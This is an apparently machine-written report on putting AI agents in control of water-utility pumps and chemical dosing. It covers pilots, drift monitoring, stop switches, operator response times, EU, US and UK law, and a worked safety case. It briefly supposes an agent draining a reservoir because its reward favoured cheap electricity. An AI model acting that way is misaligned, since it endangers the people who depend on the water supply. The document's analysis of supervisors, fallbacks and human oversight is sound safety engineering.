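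The company widened AI control by process and then by site. It tried AI control of chemical dosing at the Hwaseong works in 2019 and 2020, then ran a wider pilot there from January 2021 to April 2022. The 16-month pilot covered every season but only one summer monsoon. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* set the end of 2024 as the target for 43 plants, and Shin reports that all 43 have been established. Shin's timeline puts performance verification in 2024, the last year of the expansion. A cautious utility would finish verification at the first plant before equipping the second.

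Shin reports the savings as achieved, but *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, calls almost the same sum a projection. About 46 per cent of that sum comes from cheaper inspections rather than better control. Shin doesn't report how often operators took back control, which would be a better measure of safety than the savings. Another Korean system tests doses in a simulated plant before they are used. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*, a public research institute announced a demonstration of it in December 2025, in which seven models predict coagulant doses every hour.

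*Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tests an agent in a simulator built from four years of records from a utility with six tanks and six pump and valve stations. The agent never controlled the real pumps, but the hybrid method is still a good model for a gradual handover in pipe networks. A program finds the past day most like today and proposes the commands operators used then as a 24-hour plan. The agent replaces only the part of the plan where the simulator predicts that those commands would break a limit. A utility could begin by letting the agent replace up to two hours of the plan each day, then gradually raise that limit.

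### A gas plant as a comparison

The Fadhili plant removes acidic gases from natural gas with an amine solution, which steam then cleans for reuse. Yokogawa (2025), the control-systems company that supplied the RL agents, says it introduced them in three phases. Each phase gave the agents more sections of the unit to control, until they controlled its core process. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports that Yokogawa trained and evaluated the agents in a simulator before connecting them to the existing control system so that they could use its safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the plant's interlocks stayed intact.

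Water utilities could copy both the order and the interlocks. Adding equipment section by section also lets engineers review the reward at each step. The savings are less certain, since Engineer Live calls them preliminary and Control Global says the project was still under detailed evaluation. A water utility also can't shut down as readily as a gas plant, which can stop a unit and lose money, because a town can't go without water for long.

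### Monitoring in service

Drift usually makes the predictions less accurate before it does any harm. If the supervisor's hourly predictions of the tank level were off by 1 cm on average in the first year and are now off by 3 cm, the pump, the meters or the network must have changed, even if the level has never left its limits. Other early signs are higher electricity or chemical use per cubic metre for the same result, and readings outside the range the tests covered.

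A rising number of supervisor interventions is another sign, but it has to be compared with a baseline. If the supervisor intervened twice a week on average during commissioning, and the interventions are independent, seven or more in one week would happen by chance about once in four years, so seven is a reasonable threshold for a review. A threshold of six would cause a false alarm about once every 14 months. The program should count a run of interventions on the same problem as one episode, such as when the supervisor trims a command every minute for an hour.

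A count of zero may only mean that the supervisor has stopped working. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board requires a built-in way to test alarms on unattended works, and at least weekly checks of the communication and control system. Technicians can similarly test an agent's supervisor safely by disconnecting its output from the pump, feeding in a command it should block, and confirming that it does.

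After an incident, investigators have to know whether a pump stopped because the agent requested it, the supervisor changed the request, an operator stepped in or an interlock tripped. Each log entry needs the readings, the agent's version and request, the supervisor's decision, the command that the PLC accepted and the name of anyone who approved it. One decision every five minutes produces about 105,000 entries a year, which an ordinary computer can store easily. All the clocks must be synchronized, or the log can show events in the wrong order.

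The utility should decide in advance what each warning leads to:

| Observation | Immediate response | Before the agent returns |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock trip or broken hard limit | Fallback controller takes over | Find the cause; go back at least one stage |
| Missing or conflicting reading | Fallback controller takes over | Repair the sensor; no change of stage |
| Conditions outside the tested range | Fallback controller takes over | Wait until they pass, then extend the tests |
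| Seven interventions in a week | Narrower envelope | Review the agent, the supervisor and the plant |
| Fallback or stop switch fails a test | Agent switched off | Repair it and repeat the test |

The unusual conditions in the third row are most likely to occur in a storm, when staff are busiest. If the agent hands control to an operator then, the operator has to take over during the hardest hours with the least warning. The agent should instead hand control to an automatic fallback that can run the plant unaided, so that the operator can use the time to find out what is wrong.

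### Undoing what the agent did

Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania argues in ETN, a Finnish trade magazine, that an AI system should present a plan for reversing a change before making it. He is talking about industrial computer networks, where an engineer can restore an earlier configuration. The same rule works for an agent's software, so a utility should keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

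Changes to the plant are harder to reverse than changes to the agent. Reinstalling last month's policy doesn't remove an overdose from the pipes or bring back lost bacteria. An undo plan for dosing has to specify which outlet to shut, where to flush the water and how to warn customers. The agent should need approval for any action that has no such plan, however well the agent has performed.

An abrupt return to conventional control can also do damage. If a pump is running at full speed at the handover and the level rules call for it to be off, the PLC should slow it at its normal rate to avoid a pressure surge, even when an operator has just pressed the stop switch.

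### How much an operator can catch

Suppliers and operators of automated plants describe manual dosing as slow. Shin puts an operator's response to a sudden change in raw water at more than 30 minutes. RL Core says its agent cut the average response at Drayton Valley from 12 hours to one. (The company calls this a 95 per cent reduction, but it is 92 per cent.) Both have a reason to make manual dosing look slow. But if the figures are roughly right, they suggest that a plant might also wait that long for a person to correct the agent's dose.

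For a tank, a utility can turn its operators' response time into a limit on the agent. The 400 m² tank used in earlier examples must stay between 1.5 and 4.5 m. In normal demand it can rise by at most 0.45 m an hour and fall by at most 0.6 m an hour. If someone needs $\tau$ hours to notice that the level has left the agent's envelope, understand why and change the pump, the envelope has to be

$$1.5 + 0.6\,\tau \;\le\; h \;\le\; 4.5 - 0.45\,\tau.$$

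| Response time | Envelope | Storage the agent can use |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.65 to 4.39 m | 1,095 m³ |
| 30 minutes | 1.80 to 4.28 m | 990 m³ |
| 90 minutes | 2.40 to 3.83 m | 570 m³ |
| 3 hours | None | 0 m³ |

If the operator is the only protection and takes three hours to respond, no level is safe. A fallback controller in the PLC can respond in seconds, which makes most of the storage usable again. The response time in the formula should come from unannounced drills, including some at night, because people tend to underestimate how long they take to respond.

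Too many alarms slow an operator's response. If a storm sets off five alarms at each of 40 pumping stations within an hour, a new one arrives every 18 seconds on average. An operator who spends two minutes on each can deal with only 30 of the 200 in that hour. Grouping alarms by cause helps because one power failure then produces one message. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's policy distinguishes minor alarms, which the control system must be able to adjust to by itself, from major alarms, which shut the works down.

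Operators may also stop reviewing commands carefully when an agent is usually right. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and an operator reviews 24 a day. A dangerous command then appears about every six weeks, after roughly 1,000 good ones, and by then even a conscientious operator will probably be skimming. If the operator catches only half of the dangerous commands, approval halves the risk, and a safety calculation that assumes a tenfold reduction is wrong.

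Manual skill also fades when people don't use it. The clearest measurements here come from medicine. *Low Frequency, High Complexity* found that emergency doctors' skill at a heart-scanning procedure fell by more than 30 per cent after six months without practice. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found that beginners kept about 68 per cent of their reduction in errors a year later, though the confidence interval ran from 25 to 92 per cent. Both studies measured hand-eye skills, and an experienced operator may forget more slowly than a novice surgeon, but the results still suggest that an annual drill is too infrequent.

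Operators can stay in practice if the plant returns to conventional control for one week in eight and they run part of it by hand. These weeks also test the fallback and provide up-to-date data for comparison with the agent. This schedule could reduce the agent's savings by up to an eighth, which seems worthwhile for these benefits.

### Approving each action or setting the limits

Many people in the industry prefer that a human approve an agent's actions. *AI Agents in Your Water Utility* (Savic, 2025), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports a LinkedIn poll in which 55 per cent of 174 voters were comfortable with agents that recommend actions for human approval. The voters chose to take part, so the figure is only a rough guide. Lindfors told ETN that he knew of no Finnish industrial network where AI makes changes without human approval.

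One reason to prefer human approval is that a person can stop a command that satisfies every written limit but is wrong that day, for example because a hospital has asked for steady pressure during repairs. Approval also keeps operators familiar with what the agent does and leaves a clear record of who decided.

A command can become unsafe while it waits for an operator's approval. Suppose the tank is at 4.20 m with the pump at full speed while demand is low, and the agent asks to pump 240 m³/h for the next hour, which is the safe maximum at that level. If the operator takes 20 minutes to approve the request, the tank will have reached 4.35 m and the safe maximum will have dropped to 180 m³/h. The supervisor must therefore check each command again after approval. Unanswered requests must expire and leave the plant under its fallback controller.

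Automatic limits work at any hour and don't become less reliable with repetition, but they catch only the problems somebody anticipated. They are clearly better than individual approval for frequent, small actions, provided that people control the limits and no agent can loosen them. Individual approval makes sense for actions that are rare, slow or hard to undo, such as changing the sludge age, taking a filter out of service or lowering the chlorine target.

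Operators can also approve a whole day's plan at once. Patel's agent produces a 24-hour schedule that could contain 96 separate actions. Patel and colleagues limited it to 12, which an operator can read quickly, but the agent then performed less well. It produced 60 per cent fewer breaches of the tank limits than in the historical record, compared with 80 per cent fewer before the limit, and the estimated cost saving fell from 0.56 to 0.25 per cent. The comparison of breaches favours both versions of the agent, because they were tested in a simulator while the historical record came from the real network.

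### Staff, drills, the stop switch and unattended sites

An agent changes what staff do more than how many a plant needs. Visitors to Hwaseong in October 2024 noted little human involvement in setting chemical doses, but the plant still had 25 employees in two shifts, according to A1-HRD (2025), a network of Asian water utilities. A utility shouldn't cut inspections to pay for the agent, at least until the agent has run for a year within its first envelope. At Sandy City, snow prevented a check that might have found the running fluoride pump a day earlier.

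Every shift crew should practise taking over from the agent at least once a quarter, and each drill should start from a different fault, such as a frozen agent, a false sensor reading or a lost radio link. The utility should record how long the operator took to gain control and use the slowest result to set the agent's operating envelope. New staff need to run the plant by hand before they supervise the agent.

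The stop switch should cut the agent's ability to write setpoints and leave the pumps running under the fallback controller. If it stopped the pumps, operators would hesitate to use it. It should be wired to the PLC so that it still works when the agent's computer has frozen. Anyone on shift should be able to press it without asking permission, and only a person should be able to reset it. RLCore says operators can override its system at any time. A buyer can verify such a claim in an afternoon by pressing the switch at different points in the agent's cycle and timing the response.

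Unattended sites need more safeguards. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board requires a certified operator on standby at all times who can control the works remotely and reach it in reasonable time. It also requires a daily visit, automatic shutdown on a major alarm, and no automatic restart after that shutdown. For unattended plants that treat for acute contaminants, the *Wisconsin Administrative Code* requires alarms for events including overflow, flooding, loss of power and a chemical feed outside its range. It also requires a manual that names primary and secondary responders.

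A treatment works can shut down safely only while its stored water lasts, so the board also requires enough storage to meet demand. An agent that runs the reservoir down to save electricity uses up that reserve, so the reservoir's minimum level must leave enough water to last until the standby operator has arrived and finished the repair. A sewage station can't shut down while sewage is arriving, so it depends on its float switches and spare pump until the operator gets there.

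## Standards, laws and the safety case

Wisconsin law requires alarms at unattended plants. Most other safeguards that an agent needs, such as a runtime supervisor, a year in shadow mode or a float switch, are only good practice unless a statute, permit or contract requires them, and few of these do so by name.

| Document | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | AI that serves as a safety component in water supply |
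| US Safe Drinking Water Act | Binding | Quality of the water, whatever controls the plant |
| America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 | Binding on systems serving more than 3,300 people | Threat assessments and emergency plans |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) | Binding in Montana | AI that controls critical infrastructure |
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Binding on large suppliers | Security of control and information systems |
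| December 2025 guidance from CISA and partners | Voluntary | AI in operational technology |
| IEC 61508, 61511 and 62443 | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them | Functional safety and security |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advice | AI in and around safety functions |

### What the EU AI Act counts as AI

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A trained controller that outputs only a pump speed can therefore meet the definition, even though it generates no content.

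The Act generally doesn't cover fixed logic. Its preamble excludes systems that follow rules written solely by people to carry out operations automatically, which describes a pump that switches on at a set water level. Reinforcement learning policies and evolved networks are covered because their rules come from training.

Whether the Act covers classical MPC is less clear. It calculates decisions from a model of the pipes, and the preamble counts reasoning from encoded knowledge as a form of inference. The Act can also cover systems without a trained model. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps a separate rule for high-risk systems of this kind, under which only their test data has to meet the Act's quality criteria. However, the guidelines on the definition of an AI system, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page refers to,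 exclude some long-established methods of mathematical optimisation. The Act therefore probably covers an MPC that plans with a neural network but not one with a hand-written hydraulic model, although either could empty a tank.

### Is a pump optimiser a safety component?

The EU AI Act imposes few duties on AI systems in general. Most of its demanding requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and its list of these includes AI that the provider intends as a safety component in the supply of water. Under the 2026 definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them.

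The amendment then adds two rules that conflict for a pump optimiser. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation is not a safety component. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, even if the first rule would exempt it. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the same amendment, explains that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. It also leaves the provider to determine the system's purpose, which gives a vendor a reason to describe its product as an energy saver, although the second rule limits how far that description can help.

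The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, before the amendment. They classify a system by whether the AI itself directly protects the infrastructure, and they exclude systems that only optimise cost or efficiency. Both of their water examples, an AI pressure sensor and a predictor of sewer overflows that affect drinking water, qualify as high-risk, though neither system operates equipment.

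Traffic control is a closer comparison. The European Commission's draft treats software that adjusts traffic lights as a safety component, but not software that analyses traffic flow without triggering any change. A pump agent that writes setpoints looks more like the software that adjusts the lights. The Commission does not say that its test is whether software has authority over equipment, but these examples fit that test better than they fit the exclusion for optimisers.

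Backup systems also count. The draft tells assessors to consider whether a redundant system could prevent the harm, and the European Commission's online examples exempt a demand forecaster for an electricity grid because other systems handle the core safety functions. Applied to water, and assuming in each case a utility that the Act covers, this gives roughly the following:

| System | Likely class | Reason |
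|---|---|---|
| Pump optimiser, tank with independent float switches | Not high-risk | A failure mostly costs money |
| The same optimiser without them | High-risk | A failure can empty the tank and depressurise a district |
| Learned chlorine doser | Probably high-risk | A failure can leave water undisinfected |
| Learned runtime supervisor | High-risk | Its purpose is protection |

It's reasonable for good engineering to reduce legal obligations, but the case in the first row then depends on a float switch that the Act gives nobody a specific duty to test. Richmond's battery-powered valves would also have counted as a backup on paper.

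A vendor probably can't keep an agent out of the class by selling its supervisor as a separate product, because the draft treats several AI systems with one joint purpose as a single system. Requiring operator approval doesn't change the class either, apart from narrow exemptions for tasks such as preparatory work. The law therefore differs from the argument about authority, since the same duties can apply whether an agent waits for a person's approval or acts alone.

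### Which utilities are covered, and whether sewage counts

The draft limits the high-risk class to AI intended for utilities that a member state has designated as critical. A village supplier outside that group could use a machine-learning system to dose chlorine without meeting any of the high-risk duties. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the entry a "narrow gateway". A designated utility can keep its status confidential and still require compliance in its purchase contract.

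The Act's coverage of wastewater is less certain. The Act refers only to the supply of water, but the draft includes the collection, treatment and disposal of waste water. The draft's sewer example is narrower, since it concerns overflows that affect drinking water and bases the classification on drinking-water distribution. An agent that controls the air supply at a wastewater plant falls within the draft's list, but a vendor could argue from the wording of the Act that it is exempt.

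The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

### The duties from December 2027

Articles 9 to 15 set the main technical requirements. Their wording is general, and the last column is one engineering reading of it.

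| Article | Duty | For a pump agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risk throughout the system's life and test against measures set beforehand | Write pass conditions before running the simulations |
| 10 | Use suitable, representative data | Include storms and bursts; leave out periods with a faulty sensor |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Record the reward, limits, versions and test results |
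| 12 | Log events automatically | Store readings, requests and the commands actually sent |
| 13 | Give users adequate instructions | List the conditions in which the agent fails |
| 14 | Allow people to oversee and stop the system | Fit a stop switch that leaves the fallback running |
| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | Handle bad readings, tampering and a lost link |

The duties apply to water systems from 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), that date does not depend on when the supporting standards appear. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, notes that an agent already in use by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether retraining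 counts as a significant change, but giving a pump agent control of a chlorine doser as well would be much harder to call minor.

A vendor that follows a "harmonised" European standard is presumed to comply with the matching duty. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, counts one such standard, on how AI companies manage quality. The others are still in development, so a vendor designing a pump agent now has to decide for itself how much sensor error a "robust" controller must tolerate.

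For critical infrastructure, the Act also lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body.

A utility can unintentionally take on the provider's duties by developing its own agent, or by changing the purpose of a bought system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a vendor sells an energy optimiser and the utility starts relying on it to keep minimum pressure in a hospital district. Under the amended Article 25, the original vendor must normally hand over documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that the product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The utility would then have to prove the safety of software it can't examine, so it should check for that restriction before signing the contract.

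### American and British law

US drinking-water law regulates the result of treatment. The Safe Drinking Water Act leads to limits on contaminants, rules for treatment and sampling, and state programmes that certify operators, but it has no equivalent certificate for the software that sets the dose. A utility is liable for the same breach whether an agent or an operator underdoses chlorine, but the breach occurs after the water has left the works.

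America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires every community water system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its risks and resilience, including those of its automated systems and chemical handling, and to prepare an emergency plan. Each utility must repeat this every five years and certify to EPA that it has done so, but it doesn't submit the assessment. The risks named in the act are malevolent acts, such as an intruder changing a setpoint, and natural hazards, such as a flood. A controller that drains a tank because its reward favoured cheap electricity fits neither category. The requirement also doesn't apply to wastewater plants, which are federally regulated mainly through discharge permits.

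EPA tried to go further in March 2023, when it told states to check the cybersecurity of operational technology during their routine surveys of water systems. Several states and water associations sued, a court suspended the order, and EPA withdrew it that October.

Montana's 2025 act applies when AI wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. It requires the organisation that deploys the AI to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The policy is due after deployment, so the act doesn't require anyone to test or approve the agent first. The NIST framework is voluntary and general, but the agency is working on a version for critical infrastructure, called a profile.

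In the United Kingdom, the 2018 network security regulations apply to suppliers that serve at least 200,000 people with drinking water. These suppliers must take proportionate measures against risks to the systems their service relies on, and limit the effect of incidents. The regulations do not distinguish between a PLC program, a neural network and a language model. In that respect they fit the argument from authority better than the AI Act does. However, they are about keeping systems secure and running, and contain little on whether a working controller gives good commands.

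### What the December 2025 guidance demands

CISA and its partners give voluntary guidance that is more specific than any of these laws. They ask operators to start testing an AI system on equipment built for the purpose, where rough, quick tests are enough at first. Operators then run more realistic trials with real controllers before moving the system to the live plant for further tests.

Operators should arrange a fallback and set thresholds for using it. They should also add the AI system's new failure modes to their existing safety and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the system. Where AI is changing control logic, the guidance suggests building in points at which a person can intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state. For a tank, the agent might need approval to pump whenever readings from the main level sensor and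 its backup differ by more than 10 cm.

The demands on vendors are the most useful part for a utility without its own AI staff. CISA advises operators to obtain:

- a description of every AI feature in the product, with a list of its software components and where any model runs;
- notice if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- limits on what the vendor may do with plant data, including training on it;
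- an answer on whether the product can work on site without a constant internet connection;
- control over when AI features are on or off.

A utility can make all of this binding by putting it in the purchase contract. The second item matters most for an agent that several utilities use, because a fault that one of them discovers could otherwise flood another's pump room months later.

According to the guidance, existing international AI standards mostly suit ordinary information technology, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require. The three AI standards it lists, all from the European standards body ETSI, deal with security and do not explain how to show that a pump command is safe.

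### Where learned components fit the safety standards badly

IEC 61508 and 61511, the functional safety standards that define safety integrity levels (SILs), assume that each safety requirement can be traced to code. An analyst identifies a hazard and writes a requirement, such as "stop the pump at 4.5 m". A programmer implements it, and a tester finds the corresponding code and checks it. A neural network has no line of code for the 4.5 m limit that a tester could check. Its errors are also systematic, so there is no wear-out rate to put into the reliability formula. IEC 61508's software tables list the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

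This is much less of an obstacle than it seems, provided the learned component is kept out of the interlock. The safety case then depends mainly on the float switch, which engineers already know how to assess.

IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. It divides a plant's network into zones with controlled connections between them, and sets out separate duties for the plant's owner, the service provider and the product supplier. An agent that logs in correctly and uses an approved connection can comply with the whole standard and still send a harmful setpoint.

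ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with AI and functional safety directly. It sorts uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function:

| Level | Use | Example for a tank |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI works inside the safety system | A neural network decides when to trip the pump |
| B | AI helps to develop the safety system | A program proposes the trip logic |
| C | AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A pump agent makes the float switch act more often |
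| D | AI is outside and separation prevents any effect | An advice-only tool with no connection to the controls |

A second scale classifies the technology by whether existing functional safety standards are sufficient for it. They are sufficient for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods are yet known for class III. A network small enough for an engineer to prove every output correct might come close to class I, while a large policy that keeps learning while controlling the plant would plausibly be in class III.

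The scales are useful for starting a conversation with a vendor, but they come from a technical report, which contains no requirements that a product could meet or fail. ISO and IEC designed the TS 22440 series to provide such requirements, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A buyer should check which parts are in force before accepting a vendor's claim to follow the series.

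### A safety case for an agent that sets pump speeds

A safety case can bring the laws, standards and tests together for one site. This example uses the 400 m² tank again, with a frozen RL policy that sets the pump speed once an hour. The failure rates and test results are illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | With policy version 7 in control, errors overfill this tank less than once in 900 years on average and empty it less than once in 300 |
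| Operating envelope | Level between 2.30 and 4.30 m; pumping up to 300 m³/h; demand of 120 to 240 m³/h, or 360 for a three-hour fire; all readings valid |
| Hazards | Overflow, empty tank, pressure surge, low pressure in the mains, pump running dry |
| Safeguards | Runtime supervisor; limit on how fast the pump changes speed; high float that cuts the pump; low float that starts it; cut-out for low inlet pressure; local level rules as fallback |
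| Test evidence | 1,200 simulated events and 11,000 simulated ordinary days without a dangerous command; separate surge study; tests on the real PLC; 12 months in shadow mode |
| Monitoring | Prediction errors, supervisor interventions, yearly test of both floats |
| Remaining doubt | Events nobody listed; faults that affect the sensor and a float together; how often the pump fails to start |

The floor of 2.30 m is the 2.10 m that an hourly supervisor needs for a fire, plus 0.20 m to cover the time a mass-balance check takes to detect a stuck sensor. The ceiling is 0.20 m below the limit for the same reason. Together they leave the agent 800 of the 1,200 m³ of storage.

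At face value, the simulations put dangerous commands below about one in eight years. The case assumes one a year, because the simulator leaves things out. The supervisor stops nine in ten, which is the most that IEC 61511 lets anyone claim for it. The high float fails one time in 100 when a technician tests it yearly:

$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ overflows a year.}$$

The low float is just as reliable, but it has to start a pump, and the pump fails to start one time in 50:

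$$1 \times 0.1 \times (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.003 \text{ empty tanks a year.}$$

These are averages of once in 1,000 years and once in 333 years, slightly better than the claim. Surge and low pressure need separate arguments because neither float protects against them.

Changing the assumptions shows where the safety case is weak. One year of operation without a dangerous command can't rule out a rate of three a year. At that rate the tank would overflow about once in 330 years and empty about once in 110. If the utility instead lets the interval between float tests grow from one year to ten, each float fails about one time in ten, and the tank overflows once in 100 years. Delaying the tests therefore increases overflows more than tripling the agent's error rate does, and running another thousand simulations would not offset the increase.

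The safety case needs an expiry rule. The case lapses when someone retrains the agent's policy, replaces the pump or misses a float test, and the station goes back to its level-based control rules until the case is valid again.

### Who signs it

The vendor should sign for the version it supplied, the tests it ran and the known conditions in which the policy fails, and should promise to report new faults. It can't sign the safety case's top-level claim, because it doesn't maintain the float switches or staff the night shift.

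That signature should come from the utility, through a named person who can switch the agent off and pay for a new float. CISA also holds people ultimately responsible for functional safety, and advises settling each party's role in advance to avoid confusion about liability after an incident. The AI Act also divides responsibility between the provider, which has to show that the system complies, and the organisation using it, which must follow the instructions, oversee the system and keep its logs.

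Regulators approve and inspect works and judge water quality, but they don't usually sign safety cases. A regulator that signed every safety case would need experts it doesn't have, and utilities might start relying on its approval instead of doing their own checks. The regulator should still be able to read the case and refuse to let an agent act alone.

### Paperwork and independent review

Engineers have good reason to distrust safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. A safety case for a pump agent could fail in a similar way if a vendor reused one document for 40 stations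 and changed only the name of the tank.

Independent review is the usual remedy, but it adds nothing if the reviewer only reads what the first party wrote. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had signed off the work without properly checking it.

A useful reviewer therefore has to test the equipment in person. For this tank, that could take two days. The reviewer lifts the high float to check that the pump stops, freezes the agent's computer, sends the supervisor a stuck reading, and runs 50 scenarios that the vendor has never seen. The utility, not the vendor, should pay for the review, and the agent should not get its authority until the reviewer's objections have been answered.

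Small utilities can't each afford an AI specialist. They could share one review of the policy and the supervisor, which are the same at every site, and have a technician from a neighbouring utility test each site's floats, alarms and stop switch. The AI Act requires less outside scrutiny than this for water systems. For an agent that only shifts pumping to cheaper hours, within limits set by working float switches, the vendor's own assessment and a local test are probably enough. An agent that doses chlorine without approval should be reviewed by someone with the power to reject it.
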